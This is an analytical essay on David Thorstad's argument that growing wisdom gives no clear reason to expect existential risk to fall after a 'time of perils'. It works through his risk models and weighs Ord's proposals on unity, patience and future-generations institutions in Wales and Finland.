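# David Thorstad's objection to growing wisdom as the end of the Time of Perils

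## Why it matters whether, and how soon, existential risk will fall

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Some existential risks are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the people who worry most about existential risk worry mainly about human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence. Many of them also believe the danger is temporary. They think humanity acquired the power to destroy itself before it acquired the wisdom to handle that power, and that if it survives until its wisdom catches up, the risk will drop to a very low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defends a similar picture in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The philosopher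 David Thorstad replies that nobody has given a good reason to expect growing wisdom to lower the risk that far.

The dispute bears on how much it is worth, compared with fighting poverty or disease, to make extinction this century a little less likely. Many philosophers approach that question through Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison between a war that kills 99% of the world's people and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Since the future could be very long, some of Parfit's followers conclude that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. In his 2023 article *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this conclusion the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value.

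People who accept the thesis often also think that the risk is alarmingly high. In an interview in the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*, Ord put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six, which Thorstad reports as a figure for the period to 2100. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad uses the term "existential risk pessimism" for the view that risk this century is very high, and uses 20% as a round number for that risk.

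Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk is in tension with the astronomical value thesis, even though pessimism seems to support the thesis because large risks usually deserve more attention than small ones. His objection is based on arithmetic, not ethics. In his models, he grants that one should maximise expected value and that future lives count in full.

### The Simple Model

In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) described a simple model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value, and used it to ask what further assumptions would make that value vast. Thorstad (2022) extended the model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

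It makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if humanity survives it, which makes the expected value of the world

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

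Now suppose that some action X cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival brings the value of the century itself, v, plus the future that lies beyond it, v(1 − r)/r, and those add up to v/r. So the action is worth

V[X] = fr × v/r = fv.

The risk level cancels out exactly, because a pessimist has a bigger risk to cut but a shorter future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth no more than v, the value of one century. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but an action that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

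Comparing cuts of equal size in percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20%, and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. One might think this comparison fairer on the grounds that halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk.

Other changes to the model help less than one might hope when r = 20%. If each century is worth more than the last, the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk rises to 0.5v with linear growth, 4.5v with quadratic growth and 60.5v with cubic growth. Exponential growth of 25% or more per century, sustained forever, would make the value infinite, but Thorstad regards that as implausible. Lowering risk by 10% in this and every future century is worth five-ninths of v, and even a 90% cut across all centuries is worth 45v.

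### The Time of Perils model

What does rescue the thesis, in Thorstad's view, is to drop the assumption that risk stays the same. The Time of Perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. To model it, let the perilous period last N centuries, this one included, with risk r in each. Afterwards the risk per century is r_l, which is much lower, and it stays there. A world that has reached safety is worth what the Simple Model implies at the lower risk:

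V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The same action X, which cuts this century's risk by the fraction f, now has the value

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE.

The expression fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] is the value that X adds within the perilous period, by making people more likely to be alive to enjoy those centuries. It can never exceed v, so whether X has astronomical value depends on the rest of the formula, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. This factor is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, fr; the chance of then surviving the remaining N − 1 perilous centuries, (1 − r)^(N−1); and the value of the safe world that follows, V_SAFE.

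Take r = 20%, f = 10% and a perilous period of two centuries. The gain within the period is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036v. The crucial factor is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 times V_SAFE. If post-peril risk is 1% per century, V_SAFE is 99v and the action comes to about 1.6v. If post-peril risk is 0.1%, V_SAFE is 999v and the action is worth about 16v, and at 0.01% it reaches 160v. Thorstad's table extends the calculation to longer perilous periods:

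| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the running text of *High risk, low reward* Thorstad attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%. This is a slip, since his own table and formula both give 16 there.)

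The thesis therefore requires both a short perilous period and very low post-peril risk. At r = 20%, each extra century of peril multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8, so ten more centuries shrink it to about a ninth, nearly the same reduction as a tenfold increase in post-peril risk would cause. By N = 50, the level of post-peril risk hardly matters, because the chance of surviving fifty centuries at 20% risk each is about one in 70,000. The action is then worth 0.1v, the same as in the Simple Model.

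Thorstad also gives an everyday analogy, which he credits to an anonymous referee. If you faced a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life if you survived, it would make sense to spend heavily on surviving. If you faced the same daily risk for a whole year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and it would be better to spend the money on enjoying the time you had. Humanity is in a similar position to the second case if the time of perils is long.

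The "very low" risk in the bottom row of the table is 0.01% per century, 2,000 times lower than the starting 20%. It equals Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, over the coming century. So in that row human-made risk has almost vanished, unless humanity has also found a way to reduce natural risk. Such a world could still expect to last only about ten thousand more centuries, or a million years. Thorstad never sets a number at which value becomes astronomical, and he does not claim that 160v is enough by itself. He says that the action may well have astronomical value once one also allows later centuries to be better than this one.

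### Is pessimism to blame, or constant risk?

Thorstad says that in the early models, pessimism about existential risk tends to lower the value of reducing it. *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog summary of the article, suggests that, unless more is said, many people in the debate have been arguing for their opponents, because the case for reducing the risk is weaker if the risk is high than if it is low.

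In August 2022 Thorstad posted a version of the working paper, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He defined pessimism there as the view that "per-century" risk is very high, and cited Ord and the 2008 conference as examples. One commenter objected that those estimates concern this century only. Someone can give humanity a one-in-six chance of ruin in the next hundred years without holding any view about later centuries. Ord does not expect the same risk to continue forever, since in *The Precipice* he gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries would be about 16%, and the chance of lasting indefinitely would be zero.

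Thorstad granted the point about the word "pessimism", which he called "the terminological bane of my existence". An early draft had defined pessimism as a view about this century, but he then had to keep repeating the assumption that risk is constant, and readers found the draft clumsy and guessed its conclusion in advance. The wording has varied since then, with the journal article referring to risk this century and the blog summary to per-century risk.

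More than wording is at stake, because a high risk today can make risk reduction more valuable if the perilous period is short. Another commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* showed from the formula that the crucial factor rises with r, the risk per century, as long as r is smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of perilous centuries. For Ord's one in six, that means any perilous period shorter than six centuries. If N = 2 and the post-peril risk is 0.01%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20v when the risk is 2% and 160v when it is 20%. (A cut of one percentage point is still worth slightly less to the pessimist, about 80v against 98v.) So the complaint is correct. In the early models, unending high risk ruins the value of the future, and an estimate for a single century does not imply that high risk will never end.

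Several critics go further and say that constant risk was never a sensible default. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as nuclear war, from risks of transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, which may largely disappear once humanity has got through them. A commenter on the forum version added that, because nobody knows how high the risk really is, surviving another 79 centuries would be evidence about it. The most likely explanation would be that the risk had been lower than feared all along, rather than that it was high and humanity was lucky 79 times in a row. The risk we should expect in the eightieth century, given survival until then, is therefore lower than the risk we should expect now.

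Thorstad replies that objections of this sort lead to the conclusion he wanted. He agrees that many pessimists already believe in a time of perils, and says his paper can be read as showing that pessimists probably should. He claims that if someone thinks risk is very high now and that reducing it has astronomical value, they need risk to fall soon and by a large amount. The Time of Perils hypothesis thus provides the support that pessimism seemed to provide, and it has to be argued for separately. When a critic on the forum proposed that risk would naturally decline as humanity grew richer and smarter, Thorstad replied that this could well happen, but that one has to explain why it would happen and why it would be fast enough.

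This seems a fair demand, because the usual grounds for pessimism suggest that risk will rise. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given humanity unprecedented means of destruction, and future technology will probably be far more powerful. For risk to fall instead, something has to break the link between growing power and growing danger within a few centuries. Sagan and Ord both trace the danger to a lack of wisdom, so growth in wisdom is the natural candidate.

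## The case that growing wisdom will end the danger

In 1983 Carl Sagan and his colleagues described how a nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning buildings rises above the rain clouds, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests around the world. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure…* (Ord 2020) recounts this work as part of the early history of thinking about human extinction. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan wrote that the dangers arise from science and technology, but more fundamentally from our having become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". He thought we would surely destroy ourselves if we went on accumulating only power.

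Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and very soon gain the power to transform their world or wreck it. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the time of perils, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. For Sagan, then, a wise civilization refrains from some things it could do. He does not estimate the odds of survival for civilizations in general or for ours.

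Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, came closer to a prediction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *High risk, low reward* quotes his remark that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century. Prejudices might on balance recede, insights might accumulate, and people might get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. This gives some reason to expect more wisdom. But Bostrom attributes the expectation to an optimist and adds "with luck", and, as Thorstad notes, even the optimist does not claim that more sanity would be enough to end the danger.

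### Humanity at sixteen

Ord (2020) gives the fullest version of the view in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" while its power has increased rapidly, and that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from.

One of Ord's examples comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, so the crew did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare their nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, that would have been enough. But B-59 also carried the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain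 needed, and Arkhipov refused. Arkhipov acted wisely, but Ord calls his presence on that submarine the purest luck, and the safety of the world should not have depended on it.

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. If that million years were scaled to an eighty-year human life, humanity would now be sixteen. A four-year election cycle would last about three hours (Ord says four), so a politician who plans only for the next election is like a teenager who plans only for the next few hours.

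The comparison to a teenager describes humanity's problem well, but it gives no reason to think that humanity will solve it. It makes maturity seem likely because teenagers usually do grow up, but their bodies mature more or less on schedule and adults keep them away from the worst dangers. Ord concedes in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that humanity has no guardian and "will have to grow up fast".

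### How a group could be wiser than its members

*Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg 2025) quotes Ord's suggestion that we treat humanity as a group agent, "comprising all of us over all time", and ask which of its dispositions help or hurt its chances of flourishing. Ord calls the helpful ones civilizational virtues. Thorstad lists them as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. A prudent humanity would not gamble its whole future for a small gain now. To illustrate patience, Ord cites the writer Stewart Brand, who observed that environmental problems looked unsolvable because nobody could solve them in a year or two, when they needed focused effort over one to three decades.

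Ord accepts that humanity is not a coherent agent, because people disagree and compete. But he thinks the same is true of companies and countries, and we still talk about their interests and priorities. He also allows a modest reading, on which civilizational virtues are just a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses and suggest remedies.

Sandberg argues that humanity could become patient even if most people stayed impatient, because the way a group organises itself can give it abilities that no member has. He finds summativism, the view that a group has a virtue only if most of its members have it, too strict. A crew can navigate a large naval vessel that no single sailor could. Science as a whole slowly makes progress even though individual scientists are biased and fallible, because its routines weed out mistakes. In Sandberg's account, civilization became greener in a similar way,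 without the average person having to become much more far-sighted. Scientists noticed certain dangers, activists brought them to the public, and national and international bodies deliberated and responded with laws and treaties.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a virtuous group needs good motives. On stricter accounts, the members have to pursue the good end because it is good, so a market that makes everyone richer through self-interest does not count as virtuous. On a looser account, the group only needs to be disposed to behave in the right way. Virtue in this looser sense seems to be enough for lowering existential risk, since a rule that keeps dangerous viruses in the laboratory works whatever the motives of the people who voted for it.

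Sandberg concludes that a civilization can be virtuous in principle, but he is more doubtful about the present one. He calls humanity's current capacity for autonomy "questionable" because its institutions have too little control over what states do. He thinks this capacity may be slowly increasing, and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as signs of what coordination can sometimes achieve.

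### The institutions

Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity as a whole can gain the wisdom, prudence and patience it needs only through new institutions. He reasons that humanity normally learns by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened, so somebody has to act on foresight. Present governments have little incentive to do so, because most of the people their decisions affect are too young to vote or not yet born.

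Ord suggests ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations who can question the government and demand answers. Ord also considers a political chamber that would review legislation on behalf of future people, and a "constitution for humanity" with safeguards against catastrophe that would leave other choices open. According to Lacey's *Risky Business*, a report on a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ord said that the world spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, and proposed spending 1% of global GDP as a start.

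Ord presents these ideas as sketches. He leaves open how a chamber for future generations could avoid capture by today's political and corporate interests, and he told Fitch that it remains to be seen which changes would help most. There is also a chicken-and-egg problem, since a government must already be fairly patient before it will hand power to the representatives of people who cannot vote for it. Sandberg suggests going gradually, with each improvement in institutions and understanding making the next one easier.

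### Existential security

The goal is what Ord calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* collects his main statements about it. Humanity first has to preserve its potential by dealing with the immediate dangers, and also has to protect that potential by creating lasting safeguards. Ord compares this to fighting the latest fire and then making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. Humanity can do this without foreseeing every future risk, as long as it reliably takes new risks seriously and manages or avoids them from the start.

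The risk does not have to reach zero either, but Ord wants it to keep falling. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. All these risks together add up to only 10%, and the chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

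(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.009)(1 − 0.0081)… ≈ 90.5%.

This makes a huge difference to the calculations in Thorstad's model, where post-peril risk stays constant. With a perilous period of two centuries and a constant post-peril risk of 1%, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth was worth about 1.6v. If the post-peril risk starts at 1% but declines on Ord's schedule, the same action is worth about 14,000v, even if one counts only the first million centuries of safety. (A declining risk is not strictly necessary. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.)

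Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some work, such as learning how to manage existential risk, building institutions to do it, or fostering prudence and patience, lowers the risk in many centuries at once. The same effort in each century could therefore reduce the risk further and further. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. This would help even if humanity had stopped getting wiser, so it is a separate reason for optimism.

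### The argument in steps

Neither Sagan nor Ord sets the argument out as a list of premises, but a version strong enough to support the Time of Perils hypothesis would go roughly like this:

1. Existential risk is high because of a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom.
2. If humanity became much wiser, it would bring existential risk down to a very low level.
3. Humanity as a whole can become much wiser, mainly through better institutions, even if most individuals do not.
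4. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it will become that much wiser within them.
5. Once humanity is that wise, it will remain so and will manage new risks as they appear.
6. So if humanity survives the next few centuries, existential risk will fall to a very low level and then stay very low.

Ord has a decent case that the danger comes mostly from ourselves. In a 2019 talk, he put existing human-made risks at about 30 times all natural risks combined, and emerging ones at about 50 times more again. He infers that because human action causes the greatest risks, human action can also address them. This inference is less obvious than it sounds, because drivers cause traffic jams, but no driver can end one by deciding to. People need some coordination before "humanity" can choose anything. The account of group virtue matters because it explains how humanity could come to make such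 choices.

The least supported claim is that humanity *will* become wise enough, soon enough, for the perilous period to be short and the risk after it very low. *The Precipice* comes closest to arguing for this in Ord's history of progress. Before the Industrial Revolution, one person in ten could read and write, and now more than eight in ten can. People have gradually extended moral concern to women, children, foreigners and minorities, and in the last sixty years to animals and the environment. Ord thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says progress is about to stop.

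That may be right about progress in general, but Ord says that wisdom grew falteringly, if at all, over the same centuries, so we can't expect it to catch up just by extending the trend. He also says that reformers and activists had to secure the moral improvements, which did not come naturally with prosperity. Environmentalism is probably the most encouraging case, because it went from almost unnoticed to a central part of morality in a few decades. It shows that large changes in moral outlook can happen quickly, but not that the changes needed here will happen.

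### A forecast or a programme?

Ord is mostly urging people to become wiser, not predicting that they will. He writes that whether humanity survives this era is "a choice humanity will make", and that it depends on how quickly we accept the responsibilities that come with our power. In the 2019 talk he said there is strong reason to expect the risk to keep rising each century as technology advances, unless people work seriously to protect humanity. Without that effort, he expects the opposite of the Time of Perils hypothesis.

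He is still optimistic. "I believe we are up to the task," he writes in *The Precipice*, and when he described a steadily declining risk in 2019 he added, "I really do think we can achieve that." These remarks are about what humanity can do, but his estimates also imply a forecast. He gives humanity even odds of never suffering an existential catastrophe and a five-in-six chance of getting through this century without one. Together, these imply that if it does get through the century, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. He therefore expects risk to fall, though these estimates don't show how much of the fall would be due to wisdom.

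Ord also argues that the perilous period will probably be short, ending in either safety or extinction, because humanity cannot survive many centuries of such high risk. This argument does not show that safety is likely.

His later statements take the same position. In November 2020 he wrote that survival is "ultimately up to us", and at the Nuclear Threat Initiative he said that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it". The Covid-19 pandemic lowered his opinion of existing health institutions, and he concluded that people unite against a common threat for only a few months. But he still thought the world could make substantial progress on norms and institutions over decades.

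The physician Charles Bryan also treats growing wisdom as a goal to work towards. In *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction*, published in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* (2025), he cites Ord's civilizational virtues and argues that the people who make decisions for the planet should collectively embody virtues such as wisdom, justice and courage. He thus looks for these virtues in a fairly small group of leaders rather than in humanity as a whole. Bryan favours a world federation with a central authority over existential threats. He thinks inclusive democracy will not work, because people nearly always put their own interests above those of future generations, whereas Ord wants to give future generations a voice within democracy. Bryan does not predict that such leaders will appear, and he speaks only of postponing extinction.

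Justifying an effort to make humanity wiser takes less evidence than predicting that humanity will become wise. Suppose a new institution would raise the chance of reaching existential security by one in ten thousand, and that existential security means a 90% chance of lasting another million centuries. The institution would then be worth about 90 centuries of human existence, even if humanity will probably fail to become wise. Its supporters would need some reason to think it makes that much difference, but they would not have to predict success. Now suppose someone claims that preventing a pandemic this century has astronomical value because our descendants will be wise enough to keep themselves safe. That person has to say how likely our descendants are to become that wise.

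## Thorstad's case against relying on wisdom

If existential risk is high today because of new technology, more powerful technology should raise it further. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage dangers that mostly don't exist yet.

Protective technology doesn't obviously solve the problem, because people can often use it to do harm. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, where a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. He reports that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose research on such systems because mining companies and armies would probably use them too, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Whether deflection makes anyone safer therefore depends on who controls it and how careful they are. Wisdom would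 clearly help, but Thorstad asks how much wisdom we can expect and how much safer it would make us.

### What Sagan and Ord leave out

Thorstad mainly objects that the argument from wisdom is "thin on details". He says that Sagan and Ord largely fail to explain what wisdom is, why humanity would gain so much more of it, and how that gain would quickly end the perilous period and leave the risk very low afterwards.

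Philosophers have made some progress on defining wisdom for a civilization. Ord lists civilizational virtues, and Sandberg, writing after Thorstad's article was published, defines such a virtue as a trait that a civilization acquires over time and that either has good results or is good in itself. He describes a patient civilization as one that plans for the long term because it understands its situation and can limit short-term impulses. But the argument becomes trivial if a trait counts as wisdom only when it keeps humanity safe. A wise humanity would then be safe by definition, and the difficulty would be in establishing whether humanity will become wise. A useful definition would let us assess how wise humanity is without first checking whether it has survived.

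Ord's best evidence for expecting wisdom to grow is the history of moral and social progress. Thorstad doesn't discuss that history in his section on wisdom, which is a gap in his reply, though Ord's own doubts about how much wisdom has grown supply much of the argument he needs.

The most serious omission is probably an explanation of how wisdom would make us safer. To show that wisdom would cut risk a thousandfold, someone has to say which dangerous acts it would prevent, and how. For example, a wise government might ban experiments that make viruses deadlier. It would still have to find the people who ignored the ban, including those in other countries, and wisdom wouldn't automatically make it good at that.

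### Are present trends enough?

Thorstad next considers Bostrom's optimist, who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, and thinks that less prejudice and more thought about the future might lead people to take existential risk more seriously. But he calls these "moderate and familiar trends" and says they would not reduce risk nearly as much as the pessimist needs. Going from 20% per century to 0.01% requires halving the risk about eleven times.

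This reply is persuasive if the trends produce one moderate improvement, but less persuasive if they continue. Suppose that existential risk starts at 20%, halves every century until it reaches 0.01%, and then stays there. Humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving the eleven centuries of decline, even though no single century's improvement would look dramatic. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 160 times the value of a century, as much as in the most favourable case in Thorstad's table.

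So moderate progress could be enough if it lasted, but this is a demanding requirement. The halving has to be the net effect, after new technology has added its own dangers. If technology alone would double the risk every century, growing sanity would have to cut it by a factor of four every century for over a thousand years. Bostrom's optimist makes a prediction about only one century, and even that prediction depends on luck.

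### Unity

Thorstad thinks Ord's appeal to civilizational virtues is stronger than Bostrom's suggestion, because it doesn't require the average person to improve. He says the most helpful response would be to ask Ord for more details. Without those details, he picks two of the virtues and tries to work out how far each could lower the risk.

Thorstad first considers unity, which humanity gains by building institutions such as the United Nations and making trade and climate agreements. A divided humanity underinvests in safety because each government looks after its own citizens and their descendants, while an existential catastrophe would harm everyone. A united humanity would count all of those losses. But Thorstad says many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, and at least two contain more than 15%. If a nation with 5% merged with all the others, its constituency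 would grow twentyfold. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important, which is "nothing to sneeze at" but still orders of magnitude less than the pessimist needs.

The population figures need correcting, because only China and India have more than 5% of the world's people. The United States has about 4%, which makes its factor about 24, and Britain has less than 1%, which makes its factor nearly 120, so twenty isn't a true maximum. This doesn't weaken Thorstad's argument much as long as the largest countries do most of the work on safety.

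A bigger problem is that Thorstad compares a twentyfold increase in the *importance* of reducing risk with the reduction needed in the risk itself. These are different quantities, and how one affects the other depends on how well spending on safety works. A simple illustration, which is not Thorstad's, shows what his argument needs. Suppose a society chooses its spending on safety, s, to make the total of that spending and its expected loss from catastrophe as small as possible:

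s + L × r(s),

where L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and r(s) is the risk that remains after spending s. If risk is inversely proportional to spending, so that r(s) = k/s for some constant k, the best choice is to spend √(kL), which leaves a risk of √(k/L). Multiplying the stakes L by twenty then cuts the risk by √20, or about 4.5. A risk of 20% would fall to about 4.5%.

Safety spending might work better than that. Suppose every extra billion dollars removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. A society that spends the best amount then ends up with a risk inversely proportional to L, so stakes twenty times as high cut the risk from 20% to 1%. The cut would be larger only if each extra billion removed a growing percentage of the remaining risk as total spending rose. A lasting risk of 1% per century is still far too high for the astronomical value thesis to hold, even if the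 perilous period is short.

Thorstad's conclusion holds if safety has smooth returns of this kind, but some safety measures are all-or-nothing. A worldwide system for detecting new pathogens, for example, might cost 50 units and cut the risk from 20% to 0.02%, but only once it is complete. A nation that would lose 100 units in a catastrophe has an expected loss of 20, so it won't pay 50 for the system. A united world that would lose 2,000 units has an expected loss of 400, so it will pay, and a twentyfold rise in the stakes thus leads to a thousandfold fall in the risk.

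Unity could also remove dangers directly. Countries build weapons and rush out risky technologies partly because they fear their rivals will get ahead, and a single world actor would have no rivals. Ending an arms race might save money as well as lives. Thorstad's factor of twenty leaves this out because it only measures how many more people a government would care about.

The factor of twenty covers only part of the free-riding problem. Later in the same article, while discussing an argument from economic growth, Thorstad himself notes that safety is a global public good, which each nation would prefer to leave to others. The factor already accounts for a nation spending too little because it ignores foreigners' losses. But some risks depend on the least careful country, since one badly run laboratory could start a pandemic that spreads everywhere. If that country has a thousandth of the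 world's population, it bears only about a thousandth of the harm, and bringing it into a common system could make much more than a twentyfold difference.

Thorstad's calculation therefore shows that unity can't reduce risk enough merely by making governments care about more people, but it doesn't rule out larger reductions by other means. Ord's supporters would need to argue that most existential risk comes from rivalry between states, or from the neglect that such rivalry causes. That may be true of nuclear war, but by Thorstad's account, pessimists expect most of the risk to come from things like rogue artificial intelligence and sophisticated bioterrorism. Competition between countries could easily make the risk from artificial intelligence worse, but a terrorist group would still be dangerous under a single world government.

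### Patience

The other virtue Thorstad examines is patience, which humanity gains when its political systems better represent future people, for example through citizens' assemblies or government commissioners for future generations. He has no doubt that such changes can make politics more patient, and he says many of them have led to more emphasis on climate risks.

Thorstad doubts that they can make politics patient *enough*. He says the pessimist has to explain how a mostly impatient population could accept great sacrifices to reduce existential risk, mainly for the sake of the far future. He finds it hard to see how any current or feasible near-term reform could do this, and adds that voters might reasonably reject any system of government much more patient than they are.

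Sandberg points out that a group can have virtues its members lack, but this only partly answers the objection. Even the skilled crew in his example of a naval vessel may mutiny if they hate where the ship is going. Similarly, a patient institution in a democracy needs impatient people to keep supporting or at least tolerating it.

Societies sometimes accept short-term sacrifices for later benefits. For example, many countries let an independent central bank raise interest rates even when voters would rather have cheap loans. But low inflation benefits those same voters within a few years, whereas Thorstad is concerned with sacrifices for people who will live thousands of years from now.

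Thorstad may overstate how much patience the first reductions in risk require. If the chance of extinction this century is 20%, people alive today have a strong selfish reason to lower it, to protect themselves and their children, even if they don't care about the far future. That reason weakens as the risk falls. Once the risk is down to 1% per century, cutting it to 0.01% would lower a voter's own chance of dying in a catastrophe by less than one percentage point, and nearly all the benefit would go to people not yet born. So humanity needs the most patience for the later reductions, which are also the ones that make the safe future so long and valuable.

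### How the existing institutions have done

Wales has one of the best-known institutions of the kind Ord recommends. A 2015 law, most of which took effect in 2016, requires public bodies to balance present needs against those of future generations. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament, Minnis (2026) counts 55 bodies under this duty, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards. Each must publish objectives and report on its progress every year.

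A Future Generations Commissioner watches over the system for a seven-year term. The commissioner can advise, do research, review how public bodies behave and make recommendations, which the bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow. According to Minnis, the strongest of these powers is a formal review of whether a body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, published two such reviews, one on public procurement in 2020 and one on the Welsh Government in 2022. Derek Walker took over in March 2023. In February 2026 he told a Senedd committee that he planned to announce the next review after that May's election.

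The results have disappointed many of the law's supporters. In March 2026 the committee reported that public bodies were still failing to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) lists other findings, including slow implementation, low public awareness and a lack of power to hold public bodies to account. The committee wants the next Welsh Government to reform the law before the 2030 election, and its chair, Jenny Rathbone, asked for "real teeth". The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a former minister who helped scrutinise the original bill, warned that the law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

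Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, which helps the other committees think about long-term issues. In each electoral cycle the government writes a report on the future, and the committee examines it and questions the government about it. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) credits the Finnish committee with influencing economic and social policy, and even thinking about defence and conscription. The commissioner is proposing a similar committee for Wales, so this is an advocate's account. Finland created its committee after the Soviet Union collapsed and the country lost access to markets equivalent to about 40% of its GDP. Existential risk may not provide a shock that leads to similar reforms, since nobody would be left to make them after an extinction.

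The idea is spreading quickly. Finland hosted the first world summit of such parliamentary committees in 2022, and 26 countries took part. By 2025, more than 70 parliaments were taking part. Italy went further by writing fairness between generations into its constitution in 2022. It now requires lawmakers to assess how new laws will affect future generations, and according to the commissioner's paper, these assessments are already changing decisions about subsidies and budgets. This is evidence that political systems can become more patient, even with short election cycles.

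But it is evidence of modest change. Most of these bodies study, advise and question, and officials can often ignore their advice. None was set up mainly to prevent extinction. Wales doesn't control its own defence policy, so its commissioner could do little about nuclear war. The Welsh experience suggests that a legal duty to think about the long term is weak when money is short, and a far more expensive duty would presumably meet more resistance. It is harder to tell whether voters would revolt, as Thorstad suspects, because few people in Wales know much about the law and it has not required great sacrifices from them. A committee of elected politicians wants to strengthen the law, which counts slightly against his suspicion.

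### Unproven, not refuted

Thorstad allows that there might be a plausible story about how humanity could acquire some virtue strong enough to end the danger, or that a combination of many virtues might "tip the scales". Combinations deserve more attention than he gives them, because separate reductions in risk multiply. If unity and patience each cut the risk twentyfold, together they would lower it from 20% to 0.05%. If each cut it by a factor of 4.5, it would fall only to about 1%. In either case, someone would have to show that the two virtues reduce risk separately, and aren't just two reasons for taking the same precautions.

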